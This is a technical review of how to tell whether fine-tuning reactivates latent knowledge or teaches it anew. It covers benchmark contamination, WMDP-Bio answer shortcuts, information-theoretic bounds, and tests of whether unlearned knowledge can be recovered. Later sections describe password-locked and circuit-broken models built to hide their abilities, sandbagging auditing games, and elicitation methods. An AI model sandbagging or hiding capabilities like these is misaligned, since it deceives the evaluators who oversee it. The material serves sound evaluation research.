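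Contamination and skill are hard to separate because a model is often good at the tests it has seen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) therefore looks for tasks that a model is good at without having seen the questions. It places two parts of KOR-Bench, a set of puzzles with specially invented rules, in this category for both models it studied. It hypothesises that the fit between a model and a task matters even when the test data have not leaked. If random rewards improve scores on such tasks, the gains can't come from memorised answers.

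The best evidence of gains without contamination comes from Mao and colleagues, who found that some OLMo runs improved greatly on newly generated arithmetic problems. They also found that the instruction to solve a mathematics problem was important for OLMo, and this held for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B too.

These results conflict with RandomCalculation less than they seem to. Most of the large gains came from a minority of runs and checkpoints, so someone looking for steady improvement would also call them unstable. The problems were probably also easier than those in RandomCalculation. Chen and colleagues report that the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained little even though it may have seen the test. Contamination is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain.

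For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, memorised solutions and the habit of writing code probably both contributed, but no experiment has yet measured how much each did. The gain would be reactivation in either case, because both were already in the weights before fine-tuning. Unlike a memorised solution, though, a useful habit also helps the model with new questions. If the test questions were in the fine-tuning data instead, a gain could be transmission, but only of the test answers.

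Giving a model more attempts at a question can show whether it could already solve it. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out in *MATH-Beyond* that existing base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 given enough attempts, such as 1,024 per question. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes solutions the model could already produce more likely. The AIME result is weaker evidence because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%.

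### Guessable multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP-Bio avoid the problem of unreadable answers, especially when the investigator takes the option the model gives the highest probability. But the options can give the answer away. Question writers often add detail to the correct option to make sure it is right, which makes it longer than the others. The wrong options may also be implausible to anyone with a general education.

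On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest option scores 46%. For the RMU model that Łucki and colleagues tested, a rise from 29.9% to 46% would give a recovered fraction of

(46 − 29.9) ÷ (64.4 − 29.9) = 16.1 ÷ 34.5 ≈ 0.47

Fine-tuning that taught this shortcut and no biology could therefore appear to restore almost half the lost knowledge. The model reached 61.6% after ten retain-set samples, which is well above what the shortcut can provide, but a rise to 40% would be hard to interpret.

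O'Brien and colleagues had a particular need for a better measure. They trained their unfiltered comparison model only until it reached about 50% on the ordinary test, just four points above the shortcut. They therefore used two variants of WMDP-Bio:

- Robust multiple-choice keeps the four options but leaves out questions that a model can answer by shortcut.
- Cloze shows the model the question without the options. The evaluator then compares the probabilities that the model gives to the text of each possible answer, usually after adjusting for length. The model can't compare the options or eliminate the implausible ones.

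The two variants can give different results. In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues altered the models' internal activations as they ran, using changes optimised to produce correct answers to 32 separate questions. This worked surprisingly well on robust multiple-choice, even for filtered models, but not on cloze. They suspect that the models had picked up a general method for choosing among options. Removing the easiest questions therefore reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

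Cloze has the opposite weakness, in that a low score does not prove that the knowledge is absent. A model may recognise the correct answer in a list but give its exact wording a low probability. Suppression can also affect multiple-choice and written answers differently, as it did in the RMU model that Hu and colleagues retrained. A gain on both variants is therefore much better evidence of biology knowledge than a gain on only one.

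### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The starting score is below the developer's figure or changes greatly with the prompt | The starting score is too low | Test both models with several prompts and the recommended settings, and start from the best untrained score |
| The gain comes from a few runs on a small test | Chance | Average at least 30 evaluation runs and repeat the training with several seeds |
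| The share of readable answers rises with the score | The model learned the answer format | Accept correct answers in any form, or show examples of the format |
| The gain appears on old benchmarks but not on new ones | The questions were in the training data | Ask the model to complete shortened questions, and test it on newly generated problems of similar difficulty |
| The multiple-choice score rises but the cloze score does not | The model learned to pick likely options | Use both WMDP-Bio variants, and see how well the model does with the options alone |

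## Measuring how much a training signal can teach

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, sets an upper limit on how much information the training signal could have supplied for a gain that passes these checks.

### Bits and mutual information

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of four equally likely options takes two such questions, so it provides 2 bits. More generally, entropy, H, measures uncertainty as the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible outcomes, weighted by p, the probability of each. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because the result is rarely a surprise.

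In these terms, the mutual information between X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If a textbook page rules out two of a question's four equally likely options, uncertainty about the answer falls from 2 bits to 1, so the page has 1 bit of mutual information with the answer.

### The limit on what training can add

Let X be a body of facts, Z the starting weights, S the training signal and Z′ the weights after training. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no computation on data can create new information about whatever the data describe. Training computes Z′ from Z and S, along with random choices that have nothing to do with X, such as the order of the examples. It follows that

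I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; Z) + I(X; S | Z)

The last term is the information the signal carries about the facts beyond what the starting weights already hold. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) derive this bound in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* to explain why training on machine-generated data sometimes works and sometimes fails.

The bound holds because Z′ adds no information about X once Z and S are known, so all three together contain I(X; Z, S). Z′ alone can't contain more information about X than all three together, so I(X; Z′) is at most I(X; Z, S), which equals the sum of the two terms on the right of the bound.

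This is an upper bound, and training may extract much less information than the signal contains. Li, Sun and Deng trained a model to judge whether solutions were correct, but all their correct examples came from one model family and all their incorrect ones from another that wrote more tersely. The judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test levelled off.

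### Random rewards, unrelated text and teacher outputs

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own training answers, which contain nothing new about the task until a program marks them. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, conclude that all the useful information is in the rewards. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so a batch of 16 answers to each of 64 problems, the size that Shao and colleagues used, provides at most 1,024 bits. Random rewards set by a fair coin also have one bit of entropy each, but they contain no information about correctness, so I(X; S | Z) is zero apart from anything the problems themselves reveal.

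Li, Sun and Deng predict that a model trained on its own output, with no outside source of information, will get worse. When they repeatedly trained a judge model on its own verdicts, it rejected more and more of the same set of answers, until it rejected nearly all of them. Their prediction is about the information in a model's weights, while a test score depends on how much of that information appears in the model's answers. A model can lose information overall and still score higher if training makes more of the remainder usable, so the 21.4-point gain from random rewards need not contradict the prediction.

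The bound is less decisive for mathematics, where the problem itself determines the answer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) shows that computation can create information that observers with limited computing power can use. But to build a new procedure through practice, a model would need some way to distinguish better attempts from worse ones, which coin tosses can't provide.

With unrelated text, the last term of the bound is small but rarely zero. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because that would require a probability for every way the facts and the text could have turned out. An investigator can still estimate a rough upper limit by counting the test questions that the text helps to answer. On a four-choice test, each of these adds at most 2 bits, so ten biology excerpts that together answered five questions would supply no more than 10 bits.

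The bound is much looser when the training data come from a teacher model that knows the facts, because even its number sequences may carry traces of them. A three-digit number can hold almost 10 bits, so 54 of them could in principle encode several hundred bits. Most of the variation in ordinary outputs is random, and a student may be unable to decode the rest. Still, an investigator can't assume the term is near zero just because the text looks irrelevant.

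### Converting a gain into bits

The RMU model that Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned rose from 29.9% to 61.6% on 1,273 four-choice questions. To express this gain in bits, assume that each option is equally likely to be correct and that the model's errors fall evenly on the three wrong options. If the model is right with probability p, someone who sees its answer still has this much uncertainty about the correct one:

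h(p) + (1 − p) × log₂ 3, where h(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

The term h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the model is right. The other term is the uncertainty about which of the remaining three options is correct if the model is wrong. Subtracting the sum of the two terms from 2 bits gives the information in each answer.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
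| Probability of a correct answer, p | 0.299 | 0.616 |
| h(p) | 0.880 | 0.961 |
| (1 − p) × log₂ 3 | 1.111 | 0.609 |
| Remaining uncertainty (bits) | 1.991 | 1.569 |
| Information per question (bits) | 0.009 | 0.431 |
| Information over 1,273 questions (bits) | 11 | 548 |

The gain is 548 − 11 = 537 bits, or about 540. If the unlearned model's weights had contained no more of the answer key than its answers showed, the ten training samples would have had to supply at least that many bits.

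The real requirement would probably be higher. A model that learned some answers outright and guessed the rest would need to learn about 538 new answers to match the observed gain of 404 correct answers, because it would have guessed a quarter of the 538 correctly anyway. At 2 bits each, 538 answers come to 1,076 bits.

Both figures are tiny. The 537 bits are about 67 bytes, as much as 67 characters of plain English text, and the complete answer key would fit in 319 bytes. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, so about 270 of Zephyr-7B's seven billion weights could hold the 537 bits. The ten samples contained up to about 10,000 tokens, which is ample room for either amount. A dataset's small size therefore doesn't rule out transmission. The stronger evidence against it here is still that the samples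 were about general biology.

The calculation also assumes that all four options are equally likely. By the same formula, a model that went from 29.9% to 46% by learning to pick the longest option would count as gaining 178 bits, although the rule fits in one sentence and contains no biology. The extra information comes from the wording of the options, so an investigator should remove guessable questions before converting a gain into bits.

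### Training only a few numbers

Limiting how much of the model can change is another way to limit what training adds. If training sets only a few parameters, it can't add more information than those parameters can hold.

Morris and colleagues did this with a method called TinyLoRA, which uses fixed random matrices to turn a handful of trained numbers into changes throughout the network. They used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the model reached 91% on the GSM8K word problems. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another.

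The results on MATH-500 are more informative. Training just 13 numbers raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%, compared with 78.2% after training all 7.6 billion weights. So 26 bytes of trained numbers produced about three quarters of the gain from full training. This fraction is approximate because the starting and fully trained scores come from a different project. But 26 bytes could hardly hold a method for solving competition problems, so most of that method must already have been in the model.

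Training on worked solutions instead of rewards was less effective at this size, reaching 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model imitating a solution has to learn its incidental details along with the useful parts. Li, Sun and Deng calculate that if a problem has M equally good solutions, reproducing a particular one takes log₂ M extra bits, or about 10 bits when M is 1,000. A reward for correctness doesn't require these extra bits because it is the same for all M solutions.

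*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained randomly chosen weights within existing models. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. The share of the gap recovered followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained weights increased. This pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

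These experiments support reactivation only if the trained numbers together can't store enough bits to account for the gain. At 32 bits each, 100 weights can store 3,200 bits, which is more than the WMDP-Bio answer key. Thirteen 16-bit numbers can store only 208 bits, so if training them produced the RMU model's 537-bit gain, at least 329 bits would have to come from the existing weights. Part of the performance gap may also come from answer format, which takes very few bits to learn.

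### Excess description length

The bound limits what a model could have learned, while excess description length (EDL) estimates how much generalizable information it did learn from a set of questions and answers. Donoway and colleagues define EDL with an imaginary exchange between Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same training questions. Only Alice has the answers, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

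1. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's predictions. If the model gave that answer probability p, sending it costs log₂(1/p) bits, so an answer the model expected is cheap.
2. Alice and Bob both train their copies on the answer in exactly the same way, which keeps the copies identical.
3. They repeat this for each of the n answers and add up the costs. The total is the prequential description length, where "prequential" means that each prediction comes before the model has seen the answer.
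4. They can then train on the same data as many more times as they like at no further cost, because Bob now has all the answers.
5. They test the final model on new questions from the same source and measure its average cost per answer, L.

The excess description length is then

EDL = total cost of sending the answers − n × L

The subtraction removes the loss that would remain even with the final model's predictions, leaving the extra loss from starting with a worse model.

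The following made-up example compares two models on six four-choice questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss L of 2 bits per question. Both end with L = 0.5 bits, so they typically give the right answer a probability of about 71%.

| Cost of each answer (bits) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 |
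| Model B | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 − 3 = 5.5 |

Tests before and after training would show the same improvement in both models. But Model A needed only one example to reach its final performance, which suggests that it already had most of what the task required. Model B had to take in more than three times as much information.

### Random labels, single examples and answer formats

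Donoway and colleagues work through several simplified cases to show how EDL behaves. If the labels are random, encoding the answer to a four-choice question takes 2 bits, so 100 answers take 200. The model may memorise these answers, but this doesn't help it with new questions, whose answers still take 2 bits each. EDL is therefore 200 − 100 × 2 = 0, however long the training lasts. Shuffling the labels is a useful check on a real measurement, since EDL should then fall to about zero.

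A single example can be enough when a model already has several rules and only has to select the right one. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One worked example shows which kind of reply the task requires. If there are eight equally likely rules and each gives a different answer, one example identifies the right rule and contributes 3 bits to EDL. The model can then apply that rule to any number of new questions, so a small amount of information produces a large improvement.

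The mutual information between a label and a rule can't exceed the entropy of either, so Donoway and colleagues are wrong to write that it can exceed the label's. Suppose that only one of eight equally likely rules predicts "yes". Seeing "yes" identifies the rule and provides 3 bits, but it happens one time in eight. Seeing "no" eliminates one rule and provides 0.19 bits. The average is 0.54 bits, which equals the label's entropy. A yes-or-no label can't provide more than one bit on average, even though a surprising one can provide much more.

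Learning the answer format causes an early spike in EDL per example. A model that has to write "The answer is X" assigns the phrase a low probability at first, then learns it within a few examples. If the model also has to learn the subject, EDL per example may rise again later, so an investigator who stopped after the first decline could mistake teaching for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

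When a task consists of many separate facts, the model has to come across most of them before it does well on new questions. Let K be the number of facts and Δ the number of bits that knowing a fact saves on each question about it. If the training questions cover the facts at random, the expected result after n examples is

EDL ÷ n = (K × Δ ÷ n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

With 100 facts worth 2 bits each, EDL per example is 0.18 bits after 20 examples, 0.60 after 179 and 0.20 after 1,000. It is low at first because a model trained on so few examples still fails most new questions. It peaks when n is about 1.79 × K, then declines because most further examples repeat known facts. Total EDL levels off at K × Δ, which is 200 bits here.

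### Elicitation and teaching in experiments

From these patterns, Donoway and colleagues derive measurable definitions of elicitation and teaching:

| | Elicitation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| EDL per example as the dataset grows | Falls from the start | Can rise before it falls |
| Total EDL compared with the improvement | Small | Large |
| EDL per trained weight at which small add-ons such as LoRA fall behind full fine-tuning | About 0.01 to 0.1 bits | More than 1 bit |

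*Bits That Count* (2026) tested EDL on several model families and sizes, using tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation reached comparable performance with orders of magnitude less information than teaching. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference between elicitation and teaching to whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand. The measurements also predicted when LoRA would do worse than full fine-tuning.

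Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment from a companion study that used Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models. Teaching a model a skill in advance, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, turned a later task from teaching into elicitation and reduced the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100. Because the researchers chose what the model knew beforehand, the experiment gives direct evidence that prior knowledge changes EDL, which comparisons between different tasks can't provide.

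The thresholds for LoRA are less useful for the RMU model because LoRA would have had enough capacity whether the gain was elicited or taught. According to Morris and colleagues, even the smallest ordinary LoRA on a model of roughly that size trains about three million parameters. 537 bits is then about 0.0002 bits per parameter, far below both thresholds.

### Where EDL stops working

EDL assumes that the training and test questions come from the same source. Łucki and colleagues trained on general biology and tested on hazardous biology, so the formula doesn't apply to their central result. To use it, an investigator could train the unlearned model on some of the WMDP questions, test it on others, and record the model's loss on each training answer before training on it. A sharp drop in loss after a few examples would suggest stored knowledge, provided that answer format and multiple-choice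 shortcuts don't explain the drop.

The training settings also affect the result. At a lower learning rate, Model A in the example above might have improved gradually over all six questions and reached the same final performance, but with an EDL close to Model B's. A high EDL can therefore mean slow training rather than missing knowledge. Investigators should use the same settings for every model they compare. A single measurement also depends on which examples came first, so Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting how much the result varies.

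A broad test can hide narrow learning. If training reduces the loss by 1 bit per question on a topic that makes up 2% of the test, the average loss falls by only 0.02 bits. A test for hazardous knowledge therefore has to concentrate on hazardous topics, or EDL may be close to zero even after a model has learned something dangerous. EDL also doesn't show how the model improved its predictions, which could be through knowledge, a shortcut or a memorised pattern.

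Donoway and colleagues define EDL for labelled examples and leave reinforcement learning for future work. A reward gives Alice no correct answer to send, so EDL can't settle the dispute over random rewards. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) offers a partial substitute. It uses TinyLoRA to compress the change reinforcement learning makes to a model, in the extreme case to a single number, and derives performance guarantees from the compressed size. A large gain from a very small change is a sign of reactivation, but the guarantees cover only performance on new problems, not where the ability came from.

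The boundary between reactivation and teaching is also not sharp. A model may know nine of the ten steps in a procedure, or store a fact so weakly that a few examples both strengthen it and bring it out. The two ranges observed for LoRA leave a gap between 0.1 and 1 bit per weight, and no theory yet explains them. Comparing a model with others whose prior knowledge is certain is more reliable than applying a fixed cut-off.

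### Other formal accounts

An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could achieve. That minimum is usually unknown for a language model. For EDL, Donoway and colleagues replaced it with the final model's loss, which can be measured on a finite test set, and they show that the two measures converge when training approaches the best possible model.

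Li and Liu define elicitation by which answers a model can reach, without measuring information. They start from a common form of reinforcement learning that maximises reward while penalising departures from the original model. Its ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

p₀ × e^(R/β)

where p₀ is the answer's original probability, R is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a correct answer starts at 0.1% and a wrong one at 50%. The wrong answer is 500 times as likely, so the correct one overtakes it only if its reward advantage is greater than β × ln 500, or about 6.2β. With rewards of 1 and 0, β has to be below 0.16. An answer with an original probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

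Random rewards have the same average for every answer, so ideal training on them would leave the model unchanged. In this account, any systematic gain from random rewards would have to come from a feature of the training algorithm, such as GRPO's clipping.

Li and Liu distinguish answers that a model gives reliably, answers that appear only after many attempts, and answers that depend on a chain of unlikely intermediate steps. They count raising the probability of the first two kinds as elicitation and making the third kind reachable as creation. Creation usually requires an addition such as a search procedure, feedback on individual steps or outside tools. They describe accessible support as a diagnostic concept with no unique way to estimate it.

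## Testing with withheld facts and deliberately hidden abilities

Retraining an unlearned model on the hazardous subject itself can restore old facts and teach new ones, and the score afterwards doesn't separate the two. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by retraining on some of the unlearned facts and testing on others that nobody could guess from them.

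### How the withheld-facts test works

The test has four steps:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that don't help to predict one another.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on a random selection of the facts.
4. Test it on the rest.

A method that only hides knowledge probably hides all the facts in a similar way, so training that makes some of them accessible should help make the others accessible too. Since the retraining data don't contain the withheld facts, they must still have been in the model's weights if it can now answer questions about them.

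Deeb and Roger consider a fact removed if the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from chance variation in training, had the fact been different. For example, unlearning has removed the World Health Organization's founding year, 1948, if the weights would have been the same had the year been 1949. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is 0, where Y is the answer and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning.

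Withholding facts also allows much more retraining. An investigator who retrains and tests on the same facts has to use very few of them, or the training may teach the answers. With the test facts withheld, the model can train on hundreds of others for several epochs without that risk.

### Choosing independent facts

| Dataset | Content | Why one fact shouldn't reveal another |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | The date when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain doesn't help to date the release of Pac-Man |
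| MMLU | General-knowledge questions | Retraining and testing use different groups of subjects, chosen to overlap little |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | A filter removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their birth years | The years are random |

WMDP needed the most filtering because some of its questions overlap. Two, for example, are about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Deeb and Roger removed similar questions using an automatic measure of text similarity with a strict threshold, which left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions.

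The model had to learn the invented birthdays through fine-tuning before it could unlearn them, which allowed a direct check of independence. When a model that had never seen any of the birthdays received the same retraining, its best score on the withheld ones was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The difference is probably luck, because guessing on 157 questions gives a standard deviation of about 3.5 points and 31.2% was the highest score obtained. The other three datasets had no such check because the model had already learned many of their facts in pretraining.

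### Recovery of pretrained knowledge

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 with eight billion weights. They tested RMU, gradient difference (which raises the model's error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set), and training on sentences that state wrong answers. To make sure that unlearning affected the facts and not just one format, they unlearned plain sentences but retrained and tested with four-choice questions. They retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157, then repeated this with a different withheld part. Their measure was

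recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on withheld facts after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining

Also retraining the original model controls for any benefit from practising the question format. For all three methods and all three sets of pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% when unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%.

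The recovery rate is higher than the recovered fraction because it doesn't subtract a starting score. If the original model scores 70%, a model that had lost all the knowledge and scored 25% by guessing would still have a recovery rate of 25 ÷ 70, or 36%. A recovery rate of 88% corresponds to a score of 61.6%. Subtracting the 25% guessing score from both numbers gives (61.6 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25), or about 81%, so most of the knowledge came back by either measure.

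On the Years dataset, Deeb and Roger strengthened the unlearning method RMU until accuracy on retained material dropped to 25%, but accuracy on the withheld dates was still high after retraining. They also overcame RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning on harmful material harder, by searching a wider range of learning rates and training lengths.

### Facts implanted by fine-tuning

For the birthdays, recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 25%, so very little knowledge had come back in those two cases.

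Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) supports this with models that process images as well as text. During unlearning, performance collapsed much faster on invented identities added by fine-tuning than on real faces known from pretraining. The paper attributes this to implanted facts being relatively isolated from the model's other knowledge, so that unlearning can succeed by reversing the fine-tuning. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) also found that basic unlearning methods seemed to work better on fine-tuned knowledge, while methods for editing individual facts worked better on pretrained knowledge.

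Recovery may therefore be low because the model no longer contains the birthdays. If so, an unlearning method that succeeds on TOFU's invented authors could still fail on biology learned in pretraining.

The birthday result comes from a single dataset and was sensitive to small flaws in it. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates in response to a reviewer's question, most of the recovery disappeared for models unlearned with gradient difference or by training on wrong answers.

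### Birthdays hidden on purpose

Low recovery could also mean that retraining was too weak to find birthdays that were still there. Deeb and Roger therefore built a harder case, in which they knew that the model still contained the facts:

1. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%.
2. They made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, which left the information in the first half untouched.
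3. They used other random birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to suppress particular people's birthdays and couldn't just suppress birthdays in general.

The model then scored 35% on the unlearned birthdays and 82% on the retained ones. Retraining quickly raised the score on the unlearned birthdays to 83%. The recovered fraction is (83 − 35) ÷ (98 − 35), or about 0.76, but the score on the retained birthdays had also fallen to 82%, so retraining had reversed almost all of the loss specific to the unlearned ones.

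This makes it less likely that retraining failed to recover hidden birthdays in the main experiment, but doesn't rule it out, because Deeb and Roger had to search hard for settings that produced this kind of hiding. They are also unsure how well the result applies to more natural cases.

### Password-locked models

Researchers can hide whole abilities as well as single facts. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at the start and end of the prompt. Most of the training prompts for the weak behaviour contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that other odd sentences wouldn't unlock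 the model.

The score with the password shows how much ability the model is hiding. The researchers then try to reach that score without the password and know how far short they fall.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and competition mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, this took a few hundred answers. A multiple-choice answer provides at most 2 bits of information and is easy to memorise, while a full solution contains much more evidence about the kind of answer the model should produce.

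The quality of the examples mattered too. Training on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models' accuracy above Llama-7B's own but often left it far below their accuracy with the password. An investigator who had only those examples would have underestimated the hidden ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked model on a few answers from the weak model it already imitated. These answers contained little new information, yet accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. This is a small case of reactivation from a nearly uninformative signal, in models that the researchers knew had the ability.

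Locks that researchers add by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models to apply sequences of simple functions to digits. Unlocking models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that acquired it later, but it still took few examples.

### Rewards instead of examples

With reinforcement learning, a model has to produce some good answers by itself before rewards can reinforce them. In one version, called expert iteration, the locked model answered 640 problems, trained on its best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors in code, provided that the weak behaviour occasionally succeeded.

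Results in mathematics were worse when the locked model imitated a one-billion-weight model that was very bad at the subject. When the locked model imitated random tokens, reinforcement learning had no useful output to reinforce. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), reinforcement learning failed to recover a strongly locked programming ability, but fine-tuning on a smaller model's answers restored it in about 100 steps.

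### Does one task unlock another?

In Greenblatt and colleagues' models, training on one task often unlocked others. Training on examples from one branch of mathematics fully unlocked the other branches, and transfer also occurred between programming and mathematics, even when each had its own password. On MMLU, the amount of transfer varied by subject.

Models that hide an ability more selectively can resist this. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest in which one team trained five models and another tried to identify which were sandbagging, or performing below their ability. The model Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak did so only on a set of cybersecurity exercises.

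Training Cedar on a single science answer raised its score on the exercises by 17 percentage points. Training Oak on other tasks barely changed its score on the exercises, but one worked example of an exercise raised it by 35 points. Training on a different task can therefore reveal abilities that a model suppresses broadly, but it can miss an ability suppressed only on one kind of task.

### Models hidden by circuit breaking

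Circuit breaking trains a model until its internal activations on chosen material no longer point in their original direction. Hofstätter and others used it, along with password-locking, to build test models for *The Elicitation Game* (2025), which compares methods for recovering hidden abilities. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested those models again. There were two models for each hiding method, one built on a base Mistral model and one on a Mistral model tuned to follow instructions.

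| Accuracy (%) | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
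| Retraining selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Attention heads carry information from one token to another. The method in the last row finds heads that become less coordinated with their usual partners when a model underperforms. It switches them off, then trains a small adjustment to each.

Putting solved examples in the prompt worked on both password-locked models but failed on both circuit-broken ones. Writing the start of the answer failed only on the circuit-broken instruct model, where no method got above 39.2%. Adding noise failed on every model. The study's benchmarks are all multiple-choice, so scores near 0% suggest that the noise had stopped the circuit-broken models from giving usable answers.

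Fine-tuning did worse on the password-locked models than Greenblatt and colleagues' findings would suggest. But their MMLU models also needed hundreds of examples, and fine-tuning results in the newer study varied widely between runs. Putting solved examples in the prompt also gave different results in the two studies, since it didn't unlock Greenblatt and colleagues' models. How well a method works depends on how the researchers hid the ability.

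### When recovery is not proof of reactivation

Recovery on withheld facts supports reactivation only if the retraining facts don't help with the withheld ones. A shortcut that works on both sets would break this condition. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, used the same test and examined which WMDP cybersecurity questions the model improved on after retraining. The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions with improvement, compared with one of the other seven. These numbers are small, but they suggest that some of the apparent recovery came from guessing based on option length.

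The longest-option shortcut could have a large effect on the recovery rate. Using only this shortcut scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so if the original model scored 65%, a model that knew nothing else would have a recovery rate of 46 ÷ 65, or 71%. Deeb and Roger's figure of at least 88% is higher than that. Their cleanest evidence is the recovery on Years, because its questions offer four years as options and length doesn't help identify the answer.

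Even a single worked example can teach the answer. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, one example raised most models to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, including models that weren't hiding anything. The opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win every game by copying the moves it had seen.

Oak also gained more than it had been hiding. The password raised its score by only 13 points, so at least 22 of the 35 points gained from one example came from something other than removing the lock. Two honest models gained 10 points on other tests. Some of these gains may have come from ordinary abilities that the prompts had not brought out, so recovering an existing ability doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Even with training allowed, the investigating team classified only two of the five models correctly.

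### When failure is not proof of absence

Deeb and Roger warn that their test could fail if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built a defence on a similar idea. They divided the forget set into groups A, B and C, and made the model unlearn A while preserving B and C, then A and B while preserving C, and finally all three. They reason that each stage adds a separate form of suppression, so retraining on C undoes only the last.

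They applied this to Zephyr-7B with RMU and measured how much of group A returned:

| Retraining data | Accuracy on A after ordinary RMU (%) | Accuracy on A after layered RMU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from C | 43 | 26 |
| Plain text about C | 50 | 36 |
| Multiple-choice questions from B | 41 | 31 |
| Plain text about B | 48 | 44 |

The layered model scored 26% on A, about the same as guessing, after retraining only on questions from C, but 44% after training on plain text about B. If the groups are independent, much of A was still in the weights, though someone who had retrained only on C might have concluded that it was gone.

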